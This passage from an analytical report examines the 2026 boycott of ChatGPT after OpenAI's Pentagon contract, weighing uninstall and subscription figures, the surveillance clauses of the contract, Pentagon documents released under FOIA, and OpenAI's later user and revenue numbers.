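Lee compared this with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. That average probably reflects ordinary ups and downs, and the Saturday jump was far outside them. The 9% cannot mean steady growth, which would have increased uninstalls thirteenfold in a month. Daily percentage changes can average above zero even when a count doesn't grow. A count that goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100 changes by +100% and −50%, an average of +25%.

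Sensor Tower's more useful figure covers the four days to 3 March, when uninstalls averaged 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the normal rate. That added eight normal days' worth of deletions. Sensor Tower did not publish the normal daily number, so its data do not support the claim in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) that the deal had lost OpenAI "millions of its loyal customers". Deleting the app also does not close an account or cancel a subscription, and users can continue on the website.

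Lee's other American figures have similar limits.

| Measure | Reported change | What to set against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% on Saturday | The rise was from about 50 reviews to about 430 |
| ChatGPT downloads | Down 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday | They had risen 14% on Friday, so Sunday was about 6% below Thursday |
| ChatGPT's daily users | Down 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday | The total was only 2% below the previous week |
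| Visits to ChatGPT's website | Down 17% on Sunday | The comparison is with 23 February, a Monday, and people probably use ChatGPT less at weekends |
| Claude downloads | Up 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday | ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's |

The review counts are calculated backwards from Lee's figure of just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, using the reported rises of 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday. The reviews kept coming after the weekend, which makes them better evidence of anger than the Saturday percentage alone. But anyone can leave one, including people who had never paid for ChatGPT or who kept using it.

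Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's American App Store on 28 January to first that weekend, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) points to another possible cause, a Super Bowl advertising campaign about OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. That campaign took Claude into the top ten on 13 February, but by 22 February Claude had slipped more than 20 places below first, so the Pentagon dispute is a much better explanation for the later jump. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by about 60% over the Friday and Saturday, so some of the new users paid.

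An App Store ranking reflects how fast an app gains new downloads, so an app that most people already have can lose first place without losing users. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose 3% on the Monday, and by mid-March it was back at the top of the American chart.

### The boycott's own count

The QuitGPT campaign began before the contract. It first objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC (a political fundraising group) that supports Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 pledges in the campaign's early weeks. According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), the campaign said on 2 March that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action".

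FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the boycott's total soon passed 2.5 million and included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared the boycott on social media. A later count of four million also drew on "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Such a total could count one person several times, and it would include someone who shared a post but kept their subscription.

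In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower support group Psst.org, the organisers said the campaign had 4.5 million supporters and estimated that it had directly caused more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org notes that it had not verified the figures. By the organisers' estimate, only about one supporter in 22 cancelled because of the campaign. If 200,000 subscribers had each been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $48 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the annual revenue it was reporting by November. The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but the company had no publicly traded shares whose price could show this.

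The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* compared the 2.5 million with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, a share of less than 0.3%. That is a fair measure of the threat to the product, but bad publicity and unhappy staff can move a company that has lost very few customers, and OpenAI amended its contract long before the product was under threat.

The campaign wants OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's super PACs, and the company to refuse mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Because these demands cover more than weapons, the campaign's totals don't show how many people objected to the military work itself. The organisers also described a supporter in Edinburgh who had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Losing that contract would cost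 OpenAI as much as about 4,000 people cancelling a $20 monthly subscription.

### "Opportunistic and sloppy"

On Monday 2 March, Altman told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He wrote that he had been trying to calm the dispute, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Some evidence supports his stated motive. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and had told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon had started working on an alternative with OpenAI while its talks with Anthropic were failing.

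Altman asked Emil Michael, who had also negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. The result had three parts.

- The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause cites the Fourth Amendment and two national security laws.
- The Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data that it has bought.
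- The Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services.

The line about bought data mattered most because the February text had limited only the handling of "private information", which left out the location records, browsing histories and financial details that data brokers sell. Anthropic had warned about this gap in surveillance law, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that no current law closes it.

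Over that weekend, a user on X had asked whether the Pentagon might use OpenAI's models to analyse purchased data on a large scale. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". She was wrong by the Pentagon's own account of its powers. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites a 2021 report that analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the first wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported.

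Anthropic had reportedly asked for similar guarantees on purchased data, and its insistence helped end its talks. OpenAI got wording on this in three days. According to Tillipman, Anthropic wanted to state its limits outright and keep the power to enforce them, whereas OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. This would explain why officials could accept in March what they had rejected in February.

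### Why lawyers doubted the new wording

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new text "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Others doubted that it would restrain the Pentagon much.

The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman pointed out that these words could reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. The second reading would still permit surveillance that is lawful today, which was the problem Anthropic had raised.

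The word "intentionally" leaves a second gap, because agencies can pick up Americans' messages while collecting a foreigner's. The government calls this incidental collection and considers it lawful. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that in 2013 a senator asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly", months before leaked documents showed that it did. A contract could close this gap by defining domestic surveillance to include any foreseeable collection of Americans' information, but the published clauses define none of their main terms.

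Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" for a model to compile files on citizens from government and commercial databases. He also did not believe that the contract excluded intelligence agencies, because that would keep the models out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, which is a reason for caution about his suspicions but does not affect his point about the missing definition of "surveillance".

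OpenAI described that exclusion in two ways. Altman wrote that work for the intelligence agencies would need a "follow-on modification" to the contract, while the company's website says it would need a new agreement. Mulligan said that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, and told another user on X that she was not obliged to share contract language. Excluding spy agencies could count as a deployment change, because it would prevent a named use. Outsiders cannot confirm that the exclusion is binding, and by April the NSA was reportedly using another model, Anthropic's Mythos.

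The remedies are also weak. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke it, but by then the forbidden use would have happened. Tillipman explained that under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. Trump's June memorandum against companies switching off military AI has since made it riskier for a vendor to withdraw in protest.

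On 3 March Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it. Some OpenAI staff joined outside analysts in asking the company to let independent lawyers read the full contract and report back to employees. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle the doubts only by releasing the contract. Meanwhile, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the models.

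### The records released in September

In September 2026 The Intercept published reports on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept has an interest in the story because it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, but the documents came from the Pentagon.

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the armed forces for up to $200 million. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the work ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The companies were to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and share its test data. Google was also to brief the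 military on how America's adversaries use AI.

These terms show a much closer relationship than the sale of a chatbot. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, said they cast doubt on the limits companies claim to have set, because all four contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems". The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because it also covers unarmed drones and vehicles, which a company can work on without breaking a rule against autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the forecasting because it lets companies judge the risks of their own products. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

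The most disputed document is version "P00003" of OpenAI's contract. It required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined there as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day, three weeks before Anthropic's exclusion.

OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to this wording. He said the document was an earlier draft, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes how the government's account changed several times. The reporters had asked for final contracts only, and no document they received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the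 signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard this. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow.

Evans's account is plausible, because a draft and a final text can carry the same version number, and the 6 February signatures would then be on the final text. The Pentagon could settle the dispute by releasing the final text. Its spokesman said the phrase appears in no "active" contract, a narrower denial than OpenAI's "never". Whichever account is right, the document shows what the Pentagon wanted and is consistent with Hegseth's January directive.

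A low refusal rate can be useful for harmless tasks. ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, and an equally cautious model might also refuse to summarise an intelligence report about a bomb factory. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The documents do not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to accept, so either reading is possible. On 28 February OpenAI had said that it was not supplying models with the "guardrails off", which would still be true of a model that refuses less often than ChatGPT.

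The amendment of 27 February, which put OpenAI on classified networks, leaves most of these questions unanswered. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands. The Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section and all the text under the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", where the disputed phrase had appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's engineers have any power to stop a use. Evans told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement contains the three red lines.

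When Tillipman asked in March what kind of contract OpenAI had signed, the company had not said. The records partly answer this, since they show that the February text amends the prototype agreement of July 2025. Anthropic's version of that agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible deal outside the standard federal purchasing rules. OpenAI's seems likely to be the same. If so, its rights in a dispute depend on the terms the two sides agreed on, which the public has not seen.

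### The companies that took Claude's place

The Pentagon reached follow-up agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. By May it had announced eight deals, confirming Hegseth's claim that it had many other vendors.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the rest of the industry "could have closed ranks" behind Anthropic's limits but had let the government play the companies off against each other. A joint refusal would have left the Pentagon without a comparable American replacement, but it was unlikely given Altman's prediction about xAI. A company that believed it had secured the same limits in a better contract also had little reason to join.

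The public knows less about Google's terms than about OpenAI's. None of the Google or xAI documents released by September has an oversight section like the one in OpenAI's February amendment. The relevant pages may simply be missing, because The Intercept was still waiting for the Pentagon to hand over the other companies' classified-network agreements.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. As part of the same dispute, DeepMind employees resigned in October over military sales. A staff protest had made Google give up Maven in 2018, but in 2026 the company went ahead with its classified agreement despite staff objections.

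Users who left ChatGPT over military work had few alternatives among the big American companies. Claude was the popular choice, but its maker, Anthropic, had served the Pentagon since 2024. Tillipman, citing The Washington Post, wrote in March that Claude was generating proposed targets for the war with Iran through Palantir's Maven system. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Users who objected to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons had a reason to prefer Claude, but those who objected to AI in targeting had moved to another company whose AI was used for it.

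### OpenAI's users and revenue by December

The rise in uninstalls lasted longer than the first weekend. Futurism, citing Sensor Tower, reported that uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April. These figures overstate the change in users' behaviour, because ChatGPT had far more users than in spring 2025 and a bigger app normally has more uninstalls. The drop from March to April is more informative and suggests that most of the extra departures came early.

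ChatGPT kept growing, from 900 million weekly users in February to one billion at the end of July, according to 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and the article attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's gain may have come from the boycott, but the article credits its new models. By December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users.

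OpenAI also said in December that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing this with February's figure of more than 50 million, which left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the number of paying business users in February at more than nine million. Including them brings February's total to about 59 million, so the number of paying users grew by roughly 70% in the nine months after the contract, if OpenAI still counts business users the same way.

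These totals cannot show how many more subscribers OpenAI would have had without the contract. If 200,000 people did cancel, the loss would not be noticeable in a count that rose by about 41 million.

OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the slowdown to the company's newest model, and insiders said that customers had not increased their spending. The boycott is an unlikely cause, because revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, after the users had left.
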